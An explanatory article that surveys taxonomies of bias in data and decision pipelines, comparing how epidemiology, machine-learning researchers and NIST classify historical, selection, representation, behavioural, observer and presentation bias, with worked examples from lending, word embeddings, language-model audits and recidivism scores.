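# Taxonomies of bias in data and decision pipelines: selection, historical, representation, behavioural, presentation and observer bias

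## What bias means and what the stages of a decision pipeline are

Bias is a systematic departure from a standard, such as a true value, equal treatment or a stated goal. Statisticians, epidemiologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all study it, because institutions base decisions about loans, jobs, medical care and bail on data, and data can be wrong in regular, repeatable ways. Each field keeps lists of biases, and historical, selection, representation, behavioural, observer and presentation bias appear often. Writers frequently confuse these with one another and with measurement bias. The names mostly refer to different points between the world and a decision where an error or an injustice can enter. Telling them apart requires a definition of bias that holds across the fields and a map of the pipeline, which is the engineering term for the route from the world to a decision.

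### Three senses of the word

In statistics, bias belongs to a method of estimation. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess about an unknown quantity, for instance the average height of a country's adults. Each fresh sample gives a slightly different guess. The average of the guesses over all the samples one might have drawn is the expected value, written E[estimate], and the bias is the gap between that average and the truth:

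bias = E[estimate] − true value

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has a bias of two kilograms, and weighing yourself repeatedly does not remove it. If a scale's errors are instead random, and equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, it has no bias, and the average of a hundred readings will be close to the true weight. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, where they note that random error may distort any one result but evens out on average.

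A single result, right or wrong, cannot show whether a method is biased. A book review in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of someone who uses a bad procedure, drawing on only one city, but gets an accurate result because the city, unknown to them, happens to mirror the population of the United States.

Statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimator on purpose. An estimator's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. Suppose a small school has a long-run pass rate of 80%, the national rate is 90%, and only five pupils sit the exam this year. The share of the five who pass is an unbiased estimate of the school's rate, but it varies widely, with an average squared error of 0.032. An analyst who instead takes the midpoint between that share and the national rate will be five percentage points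 too high on average. But this estimate varies much less, so the average squared error falls by about two-thirds, to 0.011. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give this trade-off as a good reason to use a statistically biased method when data are scarce.

Machine-learning researchers have a second use for the word, and it names something no learner can do without. A learning program receives examples, each consisting of features x_i (a person's income and age, say) and an answer y_i, and has to find a function f that gives good answers for new cases. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) explain in *Bias in Machine Learning*, and most of them only memorise the examples. The designer therefore limits the search to some family of functions, Ω, which might contain only straight lines. The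 program then picks the member of the family with the smallest total squared error:

f* = the f in Ω that minimises Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named this preference for some functions over others "bias", and it is now usually called inductive bias. A program fits the noise in its examples if the family of functions is too wide, and misses real patterns if it is too narrow. Human vision depends on the same kind of assumption. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes flat, shaded circles that look like bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The visual system needs some such assumption because the image on the retina fits many possible scenes.

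The third sense is the everyday one, the unfair treatment of a person or group. American law distinguishes two kinds. Schwartz and colleagues describe disparate treatment as a decision that treats someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact is a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. In hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants falls below that threshold, because the women's rate is seven tenths of the men's. Courts apply no single test, however, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

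Bias in one of these senses can easily occur without bias in another. The analyst with the five pupils used a biased estimator but wronged nobody, while a landlord can hold accurate figures and still refuse tenants because of their race. The senses are also connected, as Stinson (2022) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, because morally important bias can result from statistical bias. Stinson also argues that we have to separate the meanings of the word before judging the disputed claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased.

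### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a definition that covers all of these uses, in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The bias is statistical if the standard is the true population value, moral if it is a moral norm, and legal if it is a statute. In their example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias relative to that share. Whether either also shows a moral bias depends on what the right distribution of jobs would be and how the gap arose, neither of which can be determined from a headcount.

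The philosopher Thomas Kelly developed a fuller version, the norm-theoretic account, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). It defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The word "systematic" excludes random errors. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) similarly define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some norm. They add that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias also depends on where people use the code and for what purpose.

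Inductive bias is hard to fit into Kelly's account because it doesn't seem to break any norm that anyone ought to follow. Johnson compares Kelly's account with a rival, the functional account, on which a bias is whatever lets a reasoner choose between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. On the functional account, bias is neutral in itself, and some biases are good. Kelly accommodates such cases by appealing to a presumed norm of symmetry, that one should treat like cases alike. A program that prefers a straight line to a curve with an equally good fit departs from that norm. So does the donkey in the old philosophical puzzle, which must favour one of two identical bales of hay or starve. Inductive bias is then a departure from even-handedness between hypotheses, a standard that no successful learner could meet.

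Critics have objected more strongly that the definition is too broad. *Bias*, a critical notice of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacker for a foul that the defender committed. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules, but most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased. Kelly had already considered similar cases, such as someone who makes the same mistake in long division every time. Kelly answers that the account is an explication, meaning that it deliberately makes a loose concept more precise and may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer replies that habitual errors of logic are hardly marginal. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, criticises another part of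 the defence, Kelly's distinction between a pejorative and a non-pejorative sense of "bias".

The objection matters less for the study of data than for the philosophy of language. If a clerk always reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, a statistician wants to call that error bias, whatever ordinary speakers would say. But under the broad definition, the word alone no longer implies that anyone did wrong. Danks and London accept this and conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative. The accuser still has to name the standard, the size of the departure from it and the reason it matters.

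### One system, several standards

Their simplest illustration is a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic. The car may be unbiased when measured against driving in Pittsburgh, but the same software is biased when measured against driving across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it, because it has learned local customs.

Suppose a US lender applies one cut-off score to everybody, never looks at race, and turns away a larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. The lender is unbiased by the norm against disparate treatment, provided that it did not pick the cut-off in order to exclude anyone, but it may well be biased by the norm against disparate impact. Until recently both norms applied to US consumer credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained wording that endorsed an "effects test" since 1977, according to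 *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then rewrote the regulation. Under the new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, the Act carries no liability for disparate impact, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still counts under the Fair Housing Act, which covers most home loans, and under some state laws. The change therefore mainly affects credit cards, car finance and personal loans. A bank could use the same scoring rule for mortgages and credit cards, with the same effect on the same groups, and face a federal disparate-impact claim only over the mortgages.

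The Bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. NCLC counters that for fifty years Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently read the Act as permitting them. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The two sides disagree about which standard the law sets, and more facts about loan repayment would not settle that disagreement.

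Sometimes no system can satisfy every standard at once. Suppose the law forbids lenders to use a characteristic that helps predict repayment. A model can then meet the statistical standard only by using that characteristic and so breaking the legal one. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning here, since it suggests a goal that nobody can reach.

### From the world to a decision

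To find out why a system departs from the standard it is measured against, an investigator needs to know the steps that produced the decision. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, represent those steps as a chain of functions, each of which takes the output of an earlier one as input. For example, a lender may want to use past loans to predict who will repay.

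The lender first needs a target population, the people its data are meant to describe, such as all the adults in one state who might want a loan. It has records on only some of them, and these records make up the development sample. The lender wants to know each person's creditworthiness, but this is a construct, a quantity that nobody can observe directly. It therefore uses proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for constructs, such as a credit score. The label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, is also a proxy. In this case, the label is whether a past borrower repaid the loan. The new people who apply once the system is running form the use population, and they may not resemble the people in the sample.

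| Symbol | In words | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | The features and the outcome one would ideally know; both are constructs | An applicant's real financial position; creditworthiness |
| s | Sampling: takes the N members of the target population to the n members of the sample | Whatever brought some people, and not others, into the loan records |
| r | Measurement of features: turns X into the proxies X′ | Recording income, debts and a credit score |
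| t | Measurement of the outcome: turns Y into the label Y′ | Recording "repaid" or "did not repay" |
| f_ideal | The true target: the function from X to Y across the whole target population | The rule the lender would like to have |
| f_actual | The function that the program learns from X′ to Y′ in the sample | The scoring model |
| k | Evaluation: computes one or more measures of quality, E, on m test cases | Checking scores against known outcomes |
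| h | Use: combines the model, a new case x and outside information z into a decision d | The cut-off score, and the loan officer who can overrule it |

The lender wants f_ideal but gets f_actual, which differs for three reasons. The model is fitted to data on n people instead of N, because of s. The data contain recorded quantities instead of the real ones, because of r and t. The model must also belong to the family of functions the designer allowed, which introduces inductive bias. Unfair treatment, the third sense of "bias", usually becomes visible in the last step, d, though its cause may lie in any earlier step.

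The evaluation step can miss errors in the labels, because the function k compares the model's predictions with recorded labels rather than with Y itself, which nobody can access. If the lender's records wrongly mark some people as defaulters, and the test cases come from the same records, a model that reproduces the mistake will score well. A good test result is evidence that the model predicts Y′, but E cannot establish whether Y′ is a fair stand-in for Y.

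Suresh and Guttag use two imagined hospital colleagues to show why the location of a fault matters. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many in women. The other builds a model to rate job applicants and finds that it marks women down. Both collect more data on women. The first model improves because its original data included too few female patients, which is a fault in s. The second does not change because the fault is in t. Its labels are ratings by people who marked women down, and a larger sample only adds more of the same ratings.

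The notation applies only after somebody has chosen X and Y, and that choice can itself favour one group over another. Fazelpour and Danks therefore put problem specification first in their pipeline. Their example is a university that wants to predict "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that defines success by first-year grades will rate them lower than one that uses second-year grades. A lender similarly has to choose between predicting full repayment and predicting profitability, and someone who often pays late fees might do well on profitability but badly on repayment.

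The chain continues after d. A refusal can change an applicant's finances, and an approval creates a new record of repayment or default. The lender's current model therefore helps shape both the circumstances and the records that its next model will learn from.

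## The main lists of biases and how they group them

When a lender's model fails some applicants, the cause may lie at any stage from the conditions the data describe to the final decision. Researchers have published several lists of these causes, with different headings because they had different purposes. Medical researchers wanted to know whether a treatment or exposure causes an outcome. Computer scientists wanted to know which part of a system to repair, and the US standards agency NIST wanted engineers to look for sources of bias beyond their data. A bias that has its own heading in one list may therefore fall under a broader heading in another, or be left out.

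### Medical research

*Bias in Analytic Research*, a 1979 paper by the clinical epidemiologist David Sackett, catalogues biases by the steps of a study, from reading earlier work, through choosing a sample, giving the treatment, measuring and analysing, to publication. Sampling and measurement account for 35 entries. One is volunteer bias, which arises because people who volunteer for a study are often healthier than people who decline. Another is expectation bias, called observer bias in other lists, in which the person taking a measurement tends to record what they expected to find.

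A researcher can work through such a catalogue while designing a study, but it is long, and many of its entries share a mechanism. Epidemiology textbooks now usually sort biases into three classes by how they distort a result: confounding, selection bias and information bias. Suppose researchers study whether coffee causes lung cancer. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, coffee will appear to cause cancers that smoking caused. Selection bias arises if coffee drinking and cancer both affect who takes part in the study. Information bias covers errors in what the researchers record, which can occur if patients with cancer remember their coffee drinking differently from healthy people.

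Different classes of bias need different responses. An analyst can adjust for smoking if the study recorded it, but that adjustment will not correct patients' errors in recalling their coffee drinking.

### Computer systems and social data

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias by its origin in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, attitudes and personal prejudices that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when a faulty method of random allocation favours names at the end of a list. Emergent bias appears only in use, after the population, its values or its knowledge have changed, or when the users differ from those the designers expected. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions may work well until a bank installs it where many people cannot read.

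These headings follow the order of events (before, during and after design), so a designer can ask when an unfairness entered the system. Only "emergent" reappears as the name of a bias on the later lists, where it is one entry among many. Suresh and Guttag suggest that pre-existing bias corresponds to their historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes that a dataset reflects. The match is partial because a designer's own prejudice is also pre-existing and can enter a system that uses no data.

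Olteanu and colleagues (2019) describe Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper as the first attempt they know of to characterise bias in computer systems comprehensively. *Social Data*, their review, is for researchers who use social data, the traces that users leave on platforms such as Facebook, Quora and Wikipedia. These researchers had no agreed vocabulary for their field's problems. The review uses "bias" mainly in the statistical sense and follows an idealised study from the data source through collection, processing and analysis to the interpretation of results. Pannucci and Wilkins (2010) had divided clinical trials in a similar way.

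The division also separates problems that researchers can fix from those they must accept. They usually cannot change a platform's features or its users' customs, which affect the data at the source, but they control most of the later steps. Olteanu and colleagues treat some biases as general and put them before the pipeline. These include behavioural bias and population bias, which is a mismatch between a platform's users and the target population.

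Whether a bias matters depends on the research question. In one of their examples, researchers estimate how common dyslexia is in each region of a country by counting writing errors in social media posts. Only some people with dyslexia make noticeable errors, so the count may not measure how common dyslexia is. The platform's users may also be younger than the country's population, in which case the result may not generalise. If the platform has a spell-checker, particularly one that is on by default, many errors will never reach the data. The same posts could still be adequate for a study of how people write on that platform.

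### The stages of a machine-learning project

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) objected that the phrase "biased data" covers too many problems to be useful in solving them. They named six sources of harm, each belonging to a stage of a project: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. They hoped that researchers would state which one their future papers addressed. In their 2021 paper, they added learning bias as a seventh.

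They also changed where they place historical bias. In 2019 they grouped it with measurement bias as a problem in r and t, the functions that turn constructs into recorded quantities. In 2021 they placed it in X and Y, the real distribution of people's circumstances and outcomes. The later position fits their definition better, since they say in both papers that historical bias arises even when measurement is perfect.

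The 2019 paper says the framework "partitions" the sources of harm, but also that the categories are not mutually exclusive. Assigning a bias to one stage is therefore a way of analysing a system, and it does not rule out a fault at another stage.

Four of the seven sources concern what happens after the data exist.

**Aggregation bias** arises when someone fits one model to groups in which the same features predict different outcomes. Doctors diagnose and monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. HbA1c levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model of diabetic complications may therefore suit no group well, even if the data represent all of them equally.

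A simple case shows why more data would not help. Suppose a feature x has the same distribution, centred on zero, in two groups, but the outcome is y = x in one group and y = −x in the other. If the groups are the same size, the best single straight line through the combined data is flat, and x appears useless. If 90% of people are in the first group, the line has a slope of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is close to the true slope for the majority but has the wrong sign for the minority. A model that takes group membership into account would get both right.

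**Learning bias** arises when choices about training widen the gaps in performance between different kinds of cases. For example, training with differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person in the data, partly by limiting the influence of each example. This reduces accuracy most for people with few others like them in the data. Shrinking a model to save memory can have a similar effect, because the smaller model keeps what it learned about common features at the expense of rare ones. Learning bias differs from inductive bias, the preference for some functions over others that every learner needs, although a particular inductive bias can cause learning bias.

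**Evaluation bias** arises when the test cases do not represent the use population, or when the measure of success does not suit the model's purpose. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs performed far worse on dark-skinned women than on other people. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two collections that developers commonly used as tests. A program that failed on every dark-skinned woman and succeeded on everyone else would still score 95.6% on IJB-A. The fault lies in the evaluation function, k, or in its data. It lets a bad program pass, though it does not make the program worse. It can affect a whole field because many developers use the same public tests.

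**Deployment bias** arises when people use a model for a problem other than the one it was built to solve. For example, courts have used scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend to help decide sentence lengths. It also arises when developers test a system as if it acted alone, although a person makes the final decision. Suresh and Guttag cite Stevenson's study of risk scores in Kentucky, which showed that judging such a tool in isolation gives an unrealistic idea of its benefits. The bias arises in h, the step that combines the model's output with everything else that affects the decision, which developers rarely control.

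### A loop of data, algorithm and user

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) collects biases that other researchers had described. The preprint has 23 numbered types in one flat list. Five are Suresh and Guttag's, and five more, including behavioural and population bias, come from Olteanu and colleagues. Three come from Ricardo Baeza-Yates's work on the Web, and one is Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias. The preprint's source for another five is a web page that explains types of statistical bias. Presentation bias has no number of its own because it appears with ranking bias as a subtype of user interaction bias.

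The last revised version has 19 numbered types in three groups. The groups follow a loop in which data train an algorithm, the algorithm affects what users do, and the users produce new data. A search engine is an example when it learns from clicks on results it ranked at the top.

- Data to algorithm (seven types): measurement, omitted variable, representation, aggregation, sampling and linking bias, and the longitudinal data fallacy.
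- Algorithm to user (five types): algorithmic, user interaction, popularity, emergent and evaluation bias.
- User to data (seven types): historical, population, self-selection, social, behavioural, temporal and content production bias.

The preprint already had a diagram of this loop, but its list of biases did not follow it. Mehrabi and colleagues argue that sorting biases only by whether they belong to data or to users misses how one bias leads to another. Grouping them by the loop has an advantage over listing them by stage, which makes it easy to forget that decisions affect the data collected later. But they placed each bias on the arrow where they thought it had most effect, and some placements are hard to defend. Evaluation bias is in the algorithm-to-user group, although a poor test misleads the developer before any user sees the product. Deployment bias, which would fit that group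 well, appears in neither version.

The revision cut the list from 23 entries to 19. It dropped observer bias, funding bias and cause-effect bias, and made Simpson's paradox a subtype of aggregation bias. Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in combined data vanishes or reverses within the groups that make it up. The preprint illustrates it with an imaginary nutrition study in which people who eat more pasta have a higher body mass index overall, but a lower one when compared with people at the same level of fitness. The revision also added a subtype, the modifiable areal unit problem, in which results change with the size of the areas an analyst divides a map into. With subtypes counted, the total fell from 25 to 23.

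Mehrabi and colleagues do not explain the deletions. Poor sourcing is one plausible reason, since all three entries were among the five that came from the web page. Of the other two, omitted variable bias gained citations to academic papers, and self-selection bias kept its old source but gained a new example. Another plausible reason is that the deleted entries mostly describe how researchers run and report studies, which does not fit easily into a loop of data, algorithm and user. Observer bias can still matter, because people who label training data can let their expectations affect their work.

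Dropping cause-effect bias leaves a different gap. In the preprint's example, a shop finds that members of its loyalty programme spend more than other customers and concludes that the programme works, but the customers who joined may already have been the most loyal. An epidemiologist would call this confounding. The problem becomes serious when the shop has to decide whether to keep paying for the programme. It may seem unimportant to people who build predictive models, because a shop that only wants to predict who will spend most can use membership as a feature without knowing why it predicts spending.

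### Standards bodies

In their report for NIST, Schwartz and colleagues argued that efforts to deal with bias in AI concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked people and institutions. They therefore grouped biases by source. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions, and can occur without anyone being prejudiced if most people are simply following the existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing or modelling. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to make judgements or fill in missing information.

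Of the 51 terms in their diagram, three are systemic, 24 are statistical and computational, and 24 are human. The human group includes behavioural and presentation bias among the biases of individuals, and deployment bias among the biases of groups, although Suresh and Guttag treat deployment bias as the last stage of a technical process. Historical bias is one of the three systemic entries, but the text also uses it as another name for systemic bias in general. The glossary has no entry for observer bias or selection bias, although it defines activity bias and popularity bias as forms of selection bias, and the diagram has a "Selection and sampling" heading.

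Schwartz and colleagues describe the stages of a project separately from their three kinds of bias, any of which can occur at any stage. At the planning stage, for instance, an institution's habits may determine who chooses the problem, and those people bring their own mental shortcuts. This makes the scheme useful for deciding who should act, since an engineer cannot change a hospital's admission rules. It is less useful for finding a fault, because someone who knows that a bias is "human" still does not know whether to look at the labels, the test or the final decision.

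The 2021 technical report TR 24027, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, divides the sources of unwanted bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. It has no separate group for institutional bias, which is the main difference from the NIST scheme.

### Where the six biases appear

The table shows where each scheme puts the six terms. "Missing" means the term has no entry, even if the scheme covers the problem under another name.

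| Bias | Epidemiology textbooks | Suresh and Guttag (2019 and 2021) | Mehrabi and colleagues, preprint | Mehrabi and colleagues, revised | Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Missing | The world before data collection | No. 1 | User to data | Systemic |
| Selection | One of the three classes | Missing | Missing; self-selection is no. 19 | Missing; self-selection is under user to data | A heading only, under statistical |
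| Representation | Missing | Defining and sampling the population | No. 2 | Data to algorithm | Statistical |
| Behavioural | Missing | Missing | No. 10 | User to data | Human |
| Observer | Information bias | Missing | No. 22 | Missing | Missing |
| Presentation | Missing | Missing | Under no. 16, user interaction | Under user interaction, in algorithm to user | Human |

Of the six biases, only historical and representation bias appear in all the machine-learning schemes. Selection and observer bias are standard terms in medicine, while behavioural and presentation bias, which come from research on the Web and social media, are standard in computing. Neither pair is well established in the other field. Psychometricians, who study mental and educational tests, have their own classifications, which deal mainly with measurement.

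Suresh and Guttag's framework does not use the term "observer bias", but it covers much of what a medical researcher would mean by it. They say that biases from other lists may fit into their framework according to where they arise, and they give the example of data labellers, whose own cognitive biases can distort the labels and so cause measurement bias.

### The lists in recent work

Suresh and Guttag's categories remain in use, often in altered form. In *Bias by Design*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) sorted the biases they found in data from AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish project on diseases of old age, into historical, representation and measurement bias. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, which the paper classes as representation bias. A list of occupations had at first left out homemakers, who made up 35% of the women and none of the men. The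 paper treats this omission as a labelling problem, under measurement bias.

Some of Arias-Duart and colleagues' other choices are debatable. They put sex bias under historical bias, but their main example is a shortage of women aged 80 to 89 in a study of Parkinson's disease, possibly because women with the disease die sooner. Under Suresh and Guttag's definitions, a shortage of cases is representation bias whatever caused it. Arias-Duart and colleagues note that the categories overlap, and that gender bias could count as historical or measurement bias depending on how researchers record gender.

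They also compared nine published schemes and found broad agreement about stages. All nine have one stage for data, one for building the model and one for using it. Five add an earlier stage for defining the problem, and only two add monitoring after release. Suresh and Guttag's scheme and Mehrabi and colleagues' scheme have neither of these extra stages. However, Suresh and Guttag cover part of defining the problem under measurement bias, where they warn that a single label such as average grades cannot fully capture a student's success.

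Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, drew on both of those lists, among others, for a method of predicting the harm an AI system might do. They wrote short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring, each built around one bias, and asked people and a language model which harms might follow. They used five types of bias (representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation and deployment), a selection they credit to a 2026 paper by two of them. They included historical bias under representation bias instead of listing it separately. A shorter list is easier to turn into scenarios, but Suresh and Guttag had separated these two problems for a practical reason. Collecting more cases of the same kind can help when a group is underrepresented in the data, but not when the data accurately reflect an unjust world.

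## Historical bias: accurate records of an unjust world

Historical bias is harm or injustice in the world that accurate data carry into a model. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag called it "a normative concern with the state of the world" and said it exists even with perfect sampling and feature selection. Checking the data for errors isn't enough to find historical bias, because it is judged against a value, such as equal opportunity.

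Suresh and Guttag's 2019 definition covered unwanted outcomes of any kind, but in 2021 they narrowed it to harmful ones. A lender may not want a model that approves fewer loans than the last one did, but approving fewer loans would not by itself meet the 2021 definition.

Harm can be allocative, such as withholding a loan or a job from someone, or representational, such as stigmatising or stereotyping a group. For example, a search engine disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records to people who searched for African American names. The stereotype is a representational harm in itself, and it would also cause allocative harm if it led lenders to turn down Black applicants.

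### The image search for "CEO"

In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether image results for "CEO" should show the same proportion. Such results would accurately describe the Fortune 500, but a schoolgirl who saw them might conclude that the job is for men. Suresh and Guttag say that a range of people, including those affected, should assess the harm and decide, even if the decision conflicts with accurate data. They do not propose a correct proportion themselves. Google had already raised the share of women in its results by the time they wrote.

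The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The data match the world.
2. The world falls short of some norm.
3. A system that reproduces the world therefore does harm.

The first premise is open to doubt even here. Most chief executives do not run Fortune 500 companies, so 5% may be the wrong figure for CEOs in general. Online images can also differ from other records. *Online images amplify gender bias* found more gender bias in online images than in text. The result held after controls for how often Americans search for each category, how Google ranks the images, and whether the same images recur.

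The second premise needs a specific norm. If the norm is that women should hold half of all top jobs, 5% falls short by 45 percentage points. If the norm is that equally qualified people should have equal chances, the 5% figure alone does not give the size of the shortfall.

The conclusion requires a third premise, that showing or acting on the 5% figure in this setting will hurt someone. A statistician who publishes the figure also reproduces the world as it is, but probably helps people who want to change it.

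### Word embeddings

The best-known evidence on historical bias comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, computed from a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used the distances between vectors to measure how strongly American English linked particular jobs to women or men. They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female", did the same for men, and compared each job's distance from the two averages:

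score = distance from men's words − distance from women's words

A positive score means that the job is closer to words for women. In an embedding trained on Google News, census figures for women's share of each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in scores (r² = 0.499). In each of nine older embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, the scores also correlated with women's share of jobs, though less strongly, with r² as low as 0.123. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as more women entered these occupations.

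The embeddings therefore partly record who did which job, but in every decade they also placed occupations with equal numbers of men and women closer to men's words. (The preprint, by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), had reported no such lean, but it measured women's share on a different scale.) The part of the scores that women's share of jobs doesn't explain resembles popular stereotypes. Online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was explained 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, while the census explained 45%. Garg and colleagues then removed from both the ratings and the embedding scores whatever women's share of the job could predict, and the remainders correlated at 0.81. Jobs that people rated as more feminine than their share of women predicted also tended to be closer to women's words than that share predicted.

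Whether this excess is historical bias depends on what the text is supposed to record. A newspaper archive can accurately record how journalists wrote about women, including their prejudices, without accurately recording who worked as an engineer. Suresh and Guttag in effect treat the text as a record of how journalists wrote, since their main example of historical bias is the study by Garg and colleagues. An economist who used the embedding to estimate employment would have to treat the excess as an error.

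The study also shows why the argument needs a premise about how the embedding is used. "Hysterical" was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred by 1990, a change that is useful to a historian of attitudes. A developer who removed such associations would ruin the embedding for that purpose. But the same associations could do harm in software that ranks search results or translates text.

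The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* analysed the archives of two Lebanese newspapers, Assafir and Annahar. In most of the years studied, doctor, engineer, lawyer and poet were closer to words for men, while nurse, teacher, secretary and dancer were closer to words for women.

### Language and image models

Audits of newer models also find that their output partly reflects real patterns and partly exaggerates them. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that its output reflected the real mix of gender and ethnicity within each occupation. But GPT-2 associated women with a smaller and less varied set of jobs than men. This partly matches the United States workforce, where 44.4% of women worked in 20 occupations, while the top 20 for men employed 34.8% of them. The paper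 adds that official statistics leave out women's domestic work, so the figures used to represent the real world are also incomplete.

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compared the occupations that models chose for "he" and "she" with people's beliefs about each job and with US labour statistics. The models' choices matched the beliefs more closely than the statistics. For women, the models chose stereotypically male jobs less often than expected and stereotypically female jobs more often.

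*GenderBias-VL* (2024) examined models that process both images and text, and found that the direction of their bias matched US labour statistics for most occupations. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a model that treats a job as 95% male when the true figure is 60% still has the direction right.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes a newer pattern in language models, in which women appear more often but occupational stereotypes remain. Suppose a developer's adjustments raise the share of women from 15% to 45% among a model's fictional engineers and from 85% to 98% among its fictional nurses. Women are now more common in both jobs, but a fictional nurse is still far more likely than a fictional engineer to be a woman.

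These results make it useful to split a model's distance from a norm into two parts:

norm − output = (norm − world) + (world − output)

Suppose women hold 30% of the posts in some profession, a model's output puts their share at 10%, and the norm is 50%. The model is 40 points below the norm. Twenty of those points are historical bias, because an accurate model would also fall 20 points short. The other 20 come from the model exaggerating the real disparity, which anyone can check against employment figures without agreeing on a norm.

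### Can accurate data be biased?

Some researchers would not use the word "bias" for the first 20 points. *Pseudo AI Bias* (2022) defines bias as the extent to which results are "systematically and purposely distorted", and treats fairness as a separate matter that depends on social needs. It argues that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, raised concerns about fairness but was not biased, because its scores were equally accurate for different ethnic groups. On this view, the users of such a program decide which social goal to pursue.

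It follows from Danks and London's definition that a system can be accurate and still biased, because accuracy is only one of the norms from which it can depart. Requiring bias to have a purpose is also too strict, since a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy is biased even though its error serves no purpose.

"Equally accurate" is ambiguous. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program labels some people high-risk. In both groups, it gives that label to 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it labels do reoffend.

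| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk, will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high-risk, will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to get one if they are in the first group. The data contain no errors. The difference comes entirely from the groups' different rates of reoffending, and if poverty or past discrimination caused those, the program passes their effects on to people who would not have reoffended. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites ProPublica's finding of a similar gap in COMPAS, which wrongly classified Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The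 COMPAS case is less clear-cut than the invented one because arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime.

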